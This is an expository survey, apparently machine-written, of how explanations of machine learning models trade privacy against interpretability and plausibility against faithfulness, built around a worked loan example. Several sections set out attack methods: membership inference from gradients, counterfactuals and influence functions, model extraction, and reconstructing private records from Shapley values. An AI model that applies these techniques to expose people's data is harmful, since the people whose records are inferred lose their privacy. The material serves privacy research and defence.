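# Privacy versus Interpretability and Plausibility versus Faithfulness: Trade-offs in Explaining Machine Learning Models

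## What an explanation of a model contains and what is asked of it

A machine learning model is a function that a computer fits to past examples. A bank can fit one to the records of earlier borrowers and then use it to score new applicants. The function may have millions of parameters, and even the people who built it usually cannot tell from them why an applicant got a particular score. The field of explainable machine learning tries to supply these reasons. Many of its methods take a finished model and produce a short, understandable explanation of a single decision.

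An explanation of a model can fail in two ways. It can reveal too much about the people whose data went into the system, or about the model itself, which its owner may want to keep secret. It can also convince readers without describing what the model did. Researchers commonly describe these problems as trade-offs between privacy and interpretability and between plausibility and faithfulness, though they use the word "trade-off" rather loosely.

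Consider a woman who asks a bank for a loan. The bank's model scores her below the cut-off, the bank refuses, and she asks why. To keep the arithmetic visible, suppose that the model uses two features, income and existing debt, both in units of £10,000:

$$f(x) = 2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{debt}$$

The bank lends at a score of 6 or more. She earns £30,000 and owes £10,000, so her score is 3. A real credit model would have dozens of features and might well be nonlinear. Some of the calculations below are easy only because this model is linear.

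### What the bank could send her

One candidate is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each feature changes:

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

Here $x$ is her record and $i$ indexes the features. Her gradient is (2, −3), so another £10,000 of income would add two points and another £10,000 of debt would subtract three. Because the model is linear, these numbers are also its weights, and by giving them to her the bank would reveal nearly the whole model. For a neural network, the gradient is only the slope at her record, and the next applicant's would be different.

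A gradient is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its influence on the output. SHAP and LIME are two other popular attribution methods. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP. SHAP starts from the model's average output, adds the applicant's features one at a time, and credits each with the resulting change, averaged over every possible order of adding them. For a linear model with independent features, each feature's credit is its weight times its distance from the average, $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$. If the average applicant earns £40,000 and owes £5,000, the average score is 6.5. The woman's income then contributes −2 and her debt −1.5, which gives her score of 3. LIME queries the model on many invented records near hers, fits a simple model to the outputs, and reports its coefficients.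 On the bank's linear model, it would again roughly recover the weights.

SHAP scores depend on whom the bank compares the applicant with, a choice she never sees. If the bank compares her with the average successful applicant, who earns (say) £50,000, her income accounts for −4, though neither the model nor her score has changed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through a similar case with the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). The two features share the credit equally when measured from (0, 0), but the second takes all of it when measured from (1, 0). Both answers are correct for their starting points, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. A refused loan may therefore have no single faithful attribution until someone chooses the comparison.

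Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a different kind of answer, the counterfactual explanation, which is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 was refused a loan but would have got it with £45,000. The same figures work for the woman here, since $2 \times 4.5 - 3 = 6$, and clearing her debt would also get her approved. Wachter and colleagues note that several varied counterfactuals may help more than the single closest one, because the person may not be able to make the smallest change. Each extra counterfactual also reveals more about the model. The two here lie exactly on the line between refusal and approval, and in a model with two features, two points are enough to determine that line.

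The bank could instead send her a rule, such as "refuse if income is at most £35,000 and debt is above £5,000". A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, and a rule is the path a case takes from the first test to the outcome. Each condition in the rule contains a feature and a threshold. The rule holds for everyone who meets its conditions, so it also describes how the model treats other applicants.

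The bank could instead show her the records of earlier customers. The survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) lists influential training records and nearest neighbours as example-based explanations. Showing her the record of a borrower who earned £31,000, owed £9,000 and later defaulted would make the point vividly, but it would also reveal one customer's finances to another.

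The last form of explanation is free text. A sentence such as "your income was too low" may just put an attribution into words, and it is then as reliable as that attribution. But a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people can also produce the sentence, and then nothing ensures that it reflects the bank's calculation.

### Four properties and the people who want them

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing or reasonable the explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. These definitions follow *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which is about language-processing models. The looser word "interpretability" often covers both properties. Plausibility varies with the reader. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki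 and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives the example of a graph of relevance passing between a network's layers, which may satisfy a developer but mean nothing to a customer. The paper also notes that an implausible explanation is ambiguous. If the bank attributed its decision to the number of letters in the applicant's street name, she could not tell whether the model really uses that number or the explanation is wrong.

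Privacy of personal data concerns two groups of people. The first is the earlier borrowers whose records are in the training data. One threat to them is membership inference, an attack that determines whether the training data included a given record. If the bank trained only on its own defaulters and repayers, membership alone reveals that somebody once borrowed there. The second group is the people whose cases the bank explains. Such a person's data is the query record, and she need not be in the training data. She knows her own income, so the danger to her begins when someone else sees the explanation. Anyone who reads −2 for income on her SHAP report, and who knows the weight (2) and the average (£40,000), can work out that her income is £30,000. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) therefore ask researchers to name separately the caller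 who queries the model, the data subject, and the adversary.

Model confidentiality is the owner's interest in keeping others from learning the model's parameters or building a working copy. Model extraction attacks build such a copy from the model's outputs. Oksuz and colleagues observe that extraction, strictly speaking, does not invade any individual's privacy. An attacker can still use a copied model to prepare attacks on personal data, but a measure that protects either confidentiality or privacy may do nothing to protect the other.

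According to Wachter and colleagues, the applicant may want to understand the decision, find grounds for contesting it, and learn what would change it next time. To contest it, she needs a faithful explanation, because objecting to a factor the model ignored would not help her. She must also be able to follow the explanation, and she wants her record kept private. Earlier borrowers want their records kept private too, and they gain nothing from her explanation. A developer looking for errors and an auditor checking for discrimination both need faithfulness. The developer already has the model and the data, so secrecy is hardly a concern there. A competitor would like the model and can pose as an applicant to try to obtain it.

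Wachter and colleagues list the bank's reasons for secrecy: protecting trade secrets, protecting other people's privacy, and stopping applicants from gaming the system. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, add a less respectable motive. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging, where everyone wants the best explanation, from adversarial ones, where their standard example is a refused loan. A bank that expects a challenge has reason to choose an explanation that makes the refusal look incontestable, so it needs the explanation to be plausible but has no matching need for it to be faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue in its own right, arguing that when the model is wrong, an explanation built to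 persuade is closer to a lie than to an innocent mistake.

### When two properties trade off

Suppose that every available explanation has a score $p_i$ on each property $i$, with higher scores better. Explanation $a$ dominates explanation $b$ if

$$p_i(a) \ge p_i(b) \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad p_i(a) > p_i(b) \text{ for at least one } i.$$

The Pareto frontier is the set of explanations that no other explanation dominates. Two properties trade off if switching from one explanation on the frontier to another can improve one property only by worsening the other. If some explanation is best at both, every explanation on the frontier matches it on both properties, and there is no trade-off.

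The bank can face both situations. If it wants to show the applicant a successful case close to hers, it can use a real customer's record or an invented one. The invented record informs her equally well and exposes less, so it dominates the real one. The bank might also have to choose between exact SHAP scores, scores rounded to whole numbers, and only the name of the most influential feature. Each of these options describes the model less precisely than the one before it and reveals less. All three are on the frontier, and the bank has to decide how much precision to give up for secrecy.

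Allana, Fletcher and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles*, apply such a frontier to random forests, models in which many decision trees vote. Among the trees that voted with the majority, they keep those that no other tree dominates on four measures: accuracy, the share of cases that the tree's rule covers, the share of covered cases that the rule gets right, and the rule's brevity. The explanation then draws its conditions from the remaining trees. A frontier like this depends on the candidates and measures chosen, and a better method can move it. Finding a trade-off among five methods therefore does not show that one exists among all possible methods.

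The claim that having one property does not guarantee the other is often mistaken for the stronger claim that there is a trade-off. Lyu and colleagues write of an "intrinsic tension" between faithfulness and plausibility and give two extreme examples. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. An explanation that copied the reasons the audience would have given for the decision would be perfectly plausible and have nothing to do with the model. These examples show only that neither property guarantees the other, which is also the conclusion that Lyu and colleagues draw from them. Another explanation could still score high on both. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that if people find the model's own mechanism sensible, a faithful explanation of it will be plausible too. The woman's refusal is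 such a case, since she would expect a bank to weigh low income and high debt.

*Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (Lu and Ma, 2024) tests for the conflict directly, using six attribution methods on three text-classification tasks. Shapley values (the quantity that SHAP estimates) and LIME scored higher for faithfulness than the gradient and attention methods. On two of the tasks, their four top-ranked words also overlapped by more than 60% with those chosen by GPT-4, a language model that stood in for human experts. This is modest evidence that an explanation can be both faithful and plausible, because agreement over the full rankings was weak and matching GPT-4's ranking is a limited proxy for convincing a person.

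The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness goes back to Herman's *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017), which contrasted "descriptive" explanations with "persuasive" ones. Descriptive explanations match the model as closely as their format allows, while persuasive ones match it less closely than they could and often adapt to the user's preferences and knowledge. Under these definitions a trade-off is guaranteed, because a persuasive explanation always lacks some faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg cited Herman, but their definition of "plausibility" doesn't require any loss of faithfulness. They argued only that an explanation can have one property without the other and that researchers should evaluate the two separately. They also asked researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no judgment can't show how much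 faithfulness is lost as plausibility increases. Whether more plausible explanations are less faithful thus became a question for experiments.

### What the explanation adds to a leak

Research on what explanations reveal dates from around 2019, when *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) examined whether an adversary could use explanations to infer private information about the training data. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) found 57 studies of privacy and explanation from 2019 to 2024. Oksuz and colleagues covered only attacks, analysing 25 studies, about half of them on model extraction.

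The difficulty in reading such studies is that predictions leak as well. An attacker who sees only "refused", or only the score of 3, already learns something. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define the marginal leakage of an explanation as

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{XAI}} = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

where $A$ is the attacker, $o$ the prediction, $e$ the explanation, $K$ the attacker's prior knowledge, $Q$ the number of queries allowed, and $M$ a measure of the attack's success. For membership inference, $M$ might be the share of records that the attacker classifies correctly. For extraction it might be agreement, the share of inputs on which the copied model gives the same output as the original.

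The privacy leak from an explanation should be measured against what the same attacker can do with predictions alone, rather than against chance. Suppose an attacker identifies 70% of records correctly with explanations and 68% without them, where guessing would get 50%. The explanation added only two of the 20 points above chance, so withholding it would achieve very little. This comparison requires the attack to be otherwise identical in both cases. Oksuz and colleagues point out that many studies also change the attack's query strategy or architecture when they add the explanation, so the difference measures all of those changes together.

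Marginal leakage also depends on the query budget. A competitor who knows that the bank's model is linear in two features has to find two weights and a constant. One query is enough if it returns both the score and the gradient, but not if it returns only the score. With three well-chosen queries, the scores alone are enough, so the gradient's marginal leakage is zero even though the model is completely exposed. To prevent this, the bank would have to restrict the scores themselves. If the bank had returned only "approved" or "refused", the baseline attacker would have been much weaker, and the same gradient would have added far more to what the attacker could learn.

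## How explanations reveal who was in the training data

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its inpatients' records and lets outsiders query it. An employer who knows an applicant's age, sex and a few medical details could submit them and use membership inference to decide whether the applicant's record is in the training data. If it is, the employer has learned that the applicant once stayed in the hospital. The harm depends on what the people in the training data have in common. Membership in a random sample of the whole population would reveal almost nothing about a person. Membership inference is older than research on what explanations leak, and Shokri and colleagues cite a successful 2008 attack on aggregated genetic data. As Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Model Explanations*, membership inference can also help the people in the data by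 exposing a company that used their records without permission.

Models leak membership because they usually do better on examples they have already seen. A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training records that do not carry over to new ones. Its loss, which measures how wrong an output is, is then lower on members' records than on other people's. The simplest attack classifies a record as a member's if its loss is below a threshold, but computing the loss requires the record's true label and the model's loss function. In 2019, Shokri and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use an explanation instead of these.

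### A threshold on the gradient

The attack relies on a side effect of training. Training adjusts a classifier until it labels its training records correctly and confidently, which pushes the decision boundary (the border between inputs with different outcomes) away from those records. Far from the boundary, a small change to any feature hardly alters a typical network's output, so the numbers in the gradient are close to zero and differ little from one another. A record outside the training data is more likely to lie near the boundary, where the output changes steeply and the gradient is large.

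The attacker therefore requests a gradient explanation $\phi(x)$ for a record $x$ with $n$ features and computes its variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi(x)) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\phi_i(x) - \mu\right)^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i(x)$$

If the variance is at most some threshold $\tau$, the attacker calls the record a member. Shokri and colleagues got the same results from the sum of the absolute gradients, so the useful signal is the gradient's size.

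This attack would not work on the bank's linear score, because the gradient is (2, −3) for every applicant. But suppose the bank converts the score into a probability of approval, $p$, with an S-shaped logistic curve centred on the cut-off of 6. The gradient becomes $p(1-p)$ times (2, −3). The woman with a score of 3 has a $p$ of about 0.05, a gradient of (0.09, −0.14) and a variance of about 0.03. An applicant who scores 5.5 has a gradient of (0.47, −0.71) and a variance of about 0.69. With a threshold of 0.1, an attacker would call the woman a member and the other applicant a non-member. Both guesses could easily be wrong, since a model with two weights, unlike a network with millions of parameters, cannot bend its boundary around individual borrowers.

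Shokri and colleagues first tested the attack with the best possible threshold. Finding that threshold requires knowing who the members are, so the result is a worst case for privacy. They then tried a realistic method, in which the attacker trains "shadow models" on similar data. Because the attacker knows which records went into these models, they can pick the threshold that works best on them. With three shadow models, the attack did nearly as well as with the best possible threshold.

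### Where the attack worked

Shokri and colleagues ran the attack 100 times on each of six datasets. Half of the records the attacker had to classify were members, so random guessing would get 50% right.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Features | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Which of 100 groups a shopper belongs to | 600 | 1.00 | 0.75 | Successful |
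| Texas | Which of 100 procedures a hospital patient had | 6,170 | 0.98 | 0.52 | Successful |
| CIFAR-100 | Subject of a photograph, 100 classes | 3,072 | 0.97 | 0.29 | Ineffective |
| CIFAR-10 | Subject of a photograph, 10 classes | 3,072 | 0.93 | 0.53 | Ineffective |
| Hospital | Whether a diabetic patient returns within 30 days | 127 | 0.64 | 0.61 | No better than guessing |
| Adult | Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 104 | 0.85 | 0.85 | No better than guessing |

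The Purchase and Texas models fit their training records almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones. The Adult and Hospital models did about equally well on both, which left little for any attack to exploit, and attacks that used the loss failed there too. Overfitting alone does not explain the pattern, because the gradient attack also failed on the CIFAR-100 model, which had the widest gap in performance between training and new data. Gradients vary so much from one photograph to the next that the difference between members and non-members disappears. Texas and Hospital both contain patient records, but how exposed the patients were depended on the model and the shape of the data, not on how sensitive the records were.

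The number of features also matters. On synthetic data, Shokri and colleagues found almost no correlation between gradient size and membership with up to about 100 features. With so few features, the records lie close together, and members are as likely as non-members to be near the decision boundary. The correlation appeared between 1,000 and 10,000 features, then faded as the model could no longer learn even its training data. In a separate test on the real datasets, longer training increased both overfitting and attack accuracy.

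These successes are weak evidence of marginal leakage, which is what an attacker learns from the explanation beyond what the model's output reveals. When Shokri and colleagues gave the attacker the loss as well, they found no evidence that the explanation added anything. The spread of the predicted probabilities worked nearly as well as the loss and didn't require the true label. A service that publishes probabilities therefore already leaks most of what this attack can find. The gradient matters most when the service returns only a label and an explanation.

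### Smoothed explanations and a better attack

SmoothGrad, a popular way of cleaning up gradient explanations, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients:

$$\phi_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $k$ is the number of noisy copies and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. None of the attacks by Shokri and colleagues did better than guessing against SmoothGrad, and they also failed against LIME. The evidence on LIME is limited because LIME is slow to compute and the models in that test were trained on only 1,000 records. In the same test, the plain gradient attack also failed on Purchase, so only the result on Texas is very informative.

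Shokri and colleagues were concerned by this resistance. Both methods query the model on altered inputs that may look nothing like its training data, where nobody has specified how it should behave. The models in these experiments had effectively memorised many of their training labels, and a good explanation ought to reflect that. If SmoothGrad hides this memorisation, it protects privacy by reducing the quality of the explanation, which here means its faithfulness. Shokri and colleagues argued this point but did not measure the loss of quality.

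They also conjectured that explanations of this kind are not vulnerable to membership inference. In *Please Tell Me More*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed that such explanations are vulnerable, using a stricter measure of success than the earlier work.

Average accuracy can understate or overstate the privacy risk of an attack. An attack that identifies 1% of records with certainty and guesses the rest is right 50.5% of the time on a balanced set, which looks harmless, yet it exposes real people. An attack with a good average may be unable to identify anyone with confidence. Suppose the employer tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 were patients. An attack that catches 75% of members and wrongly flags 25% of non-members would flag 75 patients and 2,475 other people, so an accusation would almost always be false. An attack that catches only 5% of members but wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members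 would flag five patients and about ten others, whereas on a balanced set 98% of its accusations would be correct.

This is why researchers now report the true-positive rate (the share of members found) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly flagged), often 0.1% or 1%. Random guessing at a 0.1% false-positive rate would find 0.1% of members. Liu and colleagues repeated the earlier kind of attack on four image datasets, giving it both the loss and an explanation. On CIFAR-100, an attack on outputs alone had an average accuracy of 66%, and adding Grad-CAM, a method that highlights image regions, raised this to 78%. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, however, the share of members found rose only from 0.5% to 0.6%, so the explanation hardly helped to identify individual members.

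Their own attack uses the explanation as a guide to where to interfere with the image. They had noticed that the same photograph gets a different explanation depending on whether the model trained on it, and that for members the model leans more on the features that matter for the class. If so, damaging those features should reduce its confidence more for members. The attack has these steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their importance in the explanation.
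2. Replace a growing share of them, most important first, and record how the model's confidence falls. Then do the same with the least important first.
3. Use a statistical test to keep the points on these two curves that best separate members from non-members of a shadow model.
4. Train a small network on those points, the loss and the image's class, and apply it to the target model.

Each replaced pixel takes a weighted average of its neighbours' values. This keeps the altered image reasonably natural, so that a fall in the model's confidence reflects the missing feature rather than an unnatural image.

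The attack succeeded with all seven explanation methods that Liu and colleagues tried, including SmoothGrad and LIME. For a representative CIFAR-100 setting, Oksuz and colleagues give an AUC of about 0.92 to 0.93 and a true-positive rate of 2.2 to 3.7% when 0.1% of non-members are wrongly flagged as members. AUC is the chance that a random member gets a higher membership score than a random non-member, and guessing gives 0.5. In the main comparison by Liu and colleagues, the attacker found 5.2% of members on CIFAR-100 using SmoothGrad explanations, and between 1.3% and 2.2% on the other three datasets. These shares are small, but well above the 0.1% that guessing would find.

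Part of this gain came from repeatedly querying the model on altered images, rather than from the explanations. Anyone with access to the model's predictions can do this. Oksuz and colleagues point to an ablation in which the researchers altered segments of the image without the explanation's guidance, and the attack still improved substantially on older ones. Liu and colleagues found that explanations helped most when the attacker could train only a few shadow models, so explanations partly substitute for computing power.

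Still, SmoothGrad's privacy turned out to be resistance to one particular attack. Liu and colleagues suspect that better explanations leak more, because an attacker can use an accurate map of the important pixels to choose which ones to damage. If they are right, the trade-off returns for a different reason. DeepLeak, a later study of 15 explanation methods, found that an explanation's sensitivity and sparsity predicted leakage better than the type of method did.

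### Distance to a counterfactual

If training pushes the boundary away from members, a member should have further to go to cross it. A counterfactual explanation reveals that distance directly. In the bank's case, the woman who needs another £15,000 of income is 1.5 units from approval. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, built an attack that calls a refused applicant a member if

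$$c(x, x') \ge \tau,$$

where $x'$ is the counterfactual and $c$ the distance to it. The attacker needs a single counterfactual and does not have to know whether the applicant really would have repaid.

A fixed distance threshold can mislead because somebody with no income and large debts is far from approval whether or not the bank trained on her record. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore also used a likelihood-ratio test, which compares each record's distance with the distance expected for that record. To estimate the expected distance, the attacker trains shadow models without the record, generates a counterfactual from each, and measures how far away the counterfactual usually is. An unusually long distance in the real model then suggests that the record was in the training data.

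The best results came from HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset with 23 features, using the counterfactual method CCHVAE. The likelihood-ratio test reached an AUC of 0.679 and found 5.13% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, about five times as many as guessing. On Adult and on Diabetes, a set of hospital records, the AUC stayed between 0.49 and 0.52 for every method.

The HELOC result also contradicts the theory behind the attack. With CCHVAE, members lay closer to their counterfactuals, so the result appeared only after Pawelczyk and colleagues reversed the threshold. CCHVAE finds counterfactuals with a generative model, a second model that learns to produce realistic records, and such models tend to produce records that resemble their training examples. If that tendency explains the result, the strongest leak in the study came from the tool that generated the explanations rather than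 from the credit model's boundary. The reversal also means that an attacker must first work out whether members lie closer to their counterfactuals or farther away, perhaps by experimenting on shadow models.

The attack matched the theory more closely on synthetic data. With linear models, it improved as the number of features grew into the thousands, and the likelihood-ratio version could beat attacks that used both the loss and the true label. With neural networks, enlarging the model did not help the attacker with 50 features but helped a lot with 150. The real datasets all had fewer than 50 features, which may be why most of them leaked so little.

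Later studies have reported larger effects. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Ezzeddine and colleagues on EEG recordings of brain activity, in which counterfactuals raised the attacker's accuracy from 58% to 77%. These figures are averages, so they do not show how many people the attacker could identify with confidence. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) introduced likelihood-ratio attacks on feature attributions and reported that, on fine-tuned image classifiers, they were significantly more successful than earlier attacks.

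### Published summaries of a whole model

A bank might prefer to publish one description of its model instead of explaining decisions one at a time. It could train a decision tree to imitate the model and release the tree, which is known as a global surrogate. *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global and Local Explainers* (Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti, 2025) compares attacks on such a tree with attacks on the model it imitates. The study used TREPAN, a method that trains the tree on an enriched copy of the model's training data, labelled by the model.

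The surrogate tree usually leaked more than the original model. The difference was largest when the attacker had no data resembling the training set and had to build shadow models from random records. For a random forest trained on Adult, a standard attack found 36% of the members when aimed at the forest and 77% when aimed at the tree. About the same share of the records it labelled as members were correct (77% for the forest and 79% for the tree). When the attacker started with a noisy sample of similar data, the attack found 67% of members through the forest and 72% through the tree, and in a few combinations the original model leaked more. More than a fifth of the people labelled as members in the Adult data were still not members, and Naretto and colleagues did not measure performance at low false-positive rates. Their results show that a surrogate can help a poorly informed attacker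 find many more members, but not that an attacker could be sure about a given person.

Allana and colleagues describe an earlier study in which surrogates of overfitted models were easier to attack than surrogates of models that had been well regularised to limit overfitting. Once a bank has published a tree, it also cannot limit how often people query the tree, as it could with an explanation service.

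Local surrogates, which imitate the model only around one case, leaked about as much about the training data as the original model, or less. Naretto and colleagues trained the surrogates on invented records near the case, which may have limited what they revealed about the real ones. But an attacker can combine many surrogates. In the team's tests, these attacks improved as the number of explained cases rose and levelled off at around 80.

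### Explanations that show training records

All of these attacks infer membership from indirect signs. If the explanation itself consists of training records, no inference is necessary. Shokri and colleagues studied this in 2019 with influence functions, which explain a decision by naming the training records that affected it most. The influence of a training record $z$ on the decision about $x$ is the change in loss when the model trains without $z$:

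$$I_x(z) = L(x, \theta_{-z}) - L(x, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the full model and $\theta_{-z}$ for those of a model trained without $z$. The explanation shows the few records with the largest influence in either direction.

A training record often has a large influence on its own prediction, so an attacker can submit somebody's record and check whether the explanation includes it. If it does, the person's record was certainly in the training data. When the explanation listed five records, this test exposed 21% of the training records in Adult and 63% in Hospital, the two datasets on which the gradient attack had done no better than guessing. The models were different (logistic regressions trained on 2,000 records), but the comparison shows that a model that is safe with one kind of explanation can be badly exposed by another.

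Shokri and colleagues then tried to recover whole training sets without knowing any of the records in advance. Random queries soon stop revealing new records, because a few odd or mislabelled records influence decisions almost everywhere and keep reappearing. After each discovery, their algorithm therefore finds the inputs on which the known record has no influence and chooses its next query from them, so that a different record has to appear. Each discovery uses up one dimension of the input space, so the number of features limits how many records the attacker can find.

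The algorithm recovered 1,790 of 1,800 dog and fish pictures (99.4%), each described by 2,048 numbers. It recovered far less of Adult and Hospital, which have just over 100 features each and contain the kind of personal data a bank or hospital would hold: 4.6% and 4.0% of 2,000 records. A simpler method, which submits each recovered record as the next query, typically recovered somewhat more, roughly a tenth of the data. It could go no further because most Adult records never appeared in any other record's explanation.

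Other popular explanations also contain pieces of the training data. *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy* (Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on seven of them, including nearest neighbours, counterfactuals chosen from real records, and charts that draw one line per training record to show how its prediction changes with, say, age. All seven allowed membership inference, and four let the attacker extract training data. Müssener and colleagues chose these methods because their output includes at least one unprocessed value from the training data, so the result does not extend to explanations in general.

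The risk is higher for some groups than for others. In the experiments of Shokri and colleagues, birds made up 0.6% of the dog and fish pictures. When the explanation showed only the most influential record, 64% of the birds were revealed as training data, against 16% of all pictures. In Hospital the figures were 61% for children under ten and 33% for all patients, although each training set included only about four such children. In Adult, people recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander were twice as exposed as the average. Black people were slightly less exposed than average, and people under 20 were hardly exposed at all. Shokri and colleagues attribute this to how easy these people's incomes were to predict. Almost nobody under 20 earned more than $50,000, so the model could predict their incomes without memorising individual cases. The people most at risk are those whose records cannot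 be predicted from the rest of the data, and they often belong to minorities. Shokri and colleagues warn that if the bank withholds such records to protect these people, they may get worse explanations.

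## How an explanation reveals the person it is about

The bank that refused the woman a loan computed her explanation from her record, so anyone who obtains the explanation may be able to infer the record from it. This could expose her even though she is not in the model's training data and so is safe from membership inference. Oksuz and colleagues use the term secondary disclosure for cases where a service makes an explanation for one person and someone else obtains it through sharing, interception or theft. *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (Luo, Jiang and Xiao, 2022) gives two examples: a company may send its explanation reports to an outside firm that checks the model, and customers may post theirs on social media.

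Some explanation tools print the applicant's data beside the scores, so anyone with the report can read the data without an attack. Others show only the scores, and people may handle these reports carelessly because they contain no incomes or debts. A thief who breaks into the bank's main database can read the incomes there and doesn't need the attack either. The attack therefore matters most where more people can see the reports than the records behind them.

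### Solving for the income

For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley formula is easy to reverse (here $\bar{x}_i$ is the average):

$$s_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x_i = \bar{x}_i + \frac{s_i}{w_i}$$

Suppose a lender's model adds 0.002 points per euro of income, the average applicant earns €30,000, and a stolen report shows −20 points for an applicant's income, measured against that average. Dividing −20 by 0.002 gives −10,000, so the applicant earns €10,000 less than average, or €20,000.

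The attacker can work out the weight and the average by applying twice themselves. Suppose they claim incomes of €25,000 and €40,000 and get back scores of −10 and +20. Dividing the 30-point difference by €15,000 gives the weight, and the line through the two results crosses zero at the average. If the two applications differ in every feature, the attacker can do this for all the features at once. Even if the scores were rounded to whole points, the attacker could still work out a person's income to within €250 either way. Only a feature with a weight of zero stays hidden, because its score is zero for everyone.

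In a Japanese technical report, *AIモデルの説明可能性LIMEとShapley値からの属性推定リスクの評価*, Toma and Kikuchi prove that exact recovery is possible in this case. Their attacker fits a linear regression that predicts features from Shapley values. The attacker needs more records of their own than there are features, because the match between scores and features has to be estimated from the data. In a small example with four features, the error was zero. When they attacked the same linear model with a decision tree, the average error was about as large as the features' spread, so the attacker also has to choose the right method. On three public datasets about income, bank marketing and credit cards, linear regression was the most vulnerable of the five types of model attacked. Recovery was not quite exact when the attacker had few records, which Toma and Kikuchi attribute to software that estimates Shapley values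 by sampling.

### Learning the way back

A nonlinear model offers no such formula, but an attacker can learn the reverse mapping from examples. Luo and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. Collect records similar to the target's. A rival bank could use its own customers.
2. Submit them to the explanation service and keep the Shapley values it returns.
3. Train a small neural network to predict a record from its Shapley values.
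4. Feed the network the target's report.

They trained models on six public datasets, deployed them on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and used IBM's explanation toolkit on their own computer. With features scaled from 0 to 1, 100 queries were enough to reconstruct private records with an average error of about 0.1. Using 1,600 queries reduced the error only slightly, so a limit on queries would have to be very low to stop the attack.

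For a neural network trained on the Adult income dataset, the attack's error was 0.077, against 0.193 for an attacker who drew values at random from the real distribution. That baseline is easy to beat, since always guessing the median would do better than a random draw. A fair test of how much extra information the explanation leaks would also give the baseline attacker the model's prediction.

Luo and colleagues also tested an attacker who has no realistic data and submits randomly invented records. To estimate one of the target's features, this attacker finds the invented records whose Shapley values for that feature are close to the target's, and averages the feature's values in those records. With the lender above, scores between −22 and −18 would come from incomes between €19,000 and €21,000, whose average is close to the target's true income. If the feature's values in the matching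 records are spread over more than 40% of its range, the attack gives no estimate.

With 100 queries, this attack produced estimates for roughly 30% of features or more, with an average error of 0.14. Luo and colleagues call this share the success rate, though it includes every estimate the attack produced, correct or not. On credit-card data, the success rate was 59% for a neural network and 45% for a random forest. Models made of many trees were generally harder to attack because their outputs change less smoothly with the features.

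The most exposed features were those the model relied on most. In one synthetic dataset, three of the twelve features determined the outcome and the rest were noise. The trained attack recovered those three with errors of 0.04 to 0.06, against 0.12 to 0.13 for the others. This is awkward for anyone who wants faithful attributions, since a score that tracks an influential feature closely also carries a lot of information about it. Luo and colleagues express the relation as

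$$I(x_i; s_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\sigma^2_{s_i}}{\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}}$$

where $I$ is the information, in bits, that the score carries about the feature, $\sigma^2_{s_i}$ is the variance of the score, and $\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}$ is the part of that variance due to sampling error. If the scores' standard deviation is ten times that of the error, the report carries about 3.3 bits, enough to place an applicant in one of ten income bands. The information falls to zero only when the score is pure noise. The derivation assumes normal distributions and in effect holds the other features fixed, so it describes a tendency more than it measures a real leak.

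Luo and colleagues tried making the reports coarser by rounding each Shapley value to one of a few levels, as few as five, but this barely reduced the trained attack's accuracy. The Adult dataset has 14 features, and even five levels each allow about six billion different reports, so a coarse report can still be unique to one record. Publishing scores for only the most important features hid the values of the other features, but the attack recovered the values of the published features as accurately as before. Dropout, a training technique that reduces overfitting, usually made the attacks *more* accurate, because it smooths the model. A technique that protects people in the training data can therefore fail to protect the person whose case is being explained, or even expose her more.

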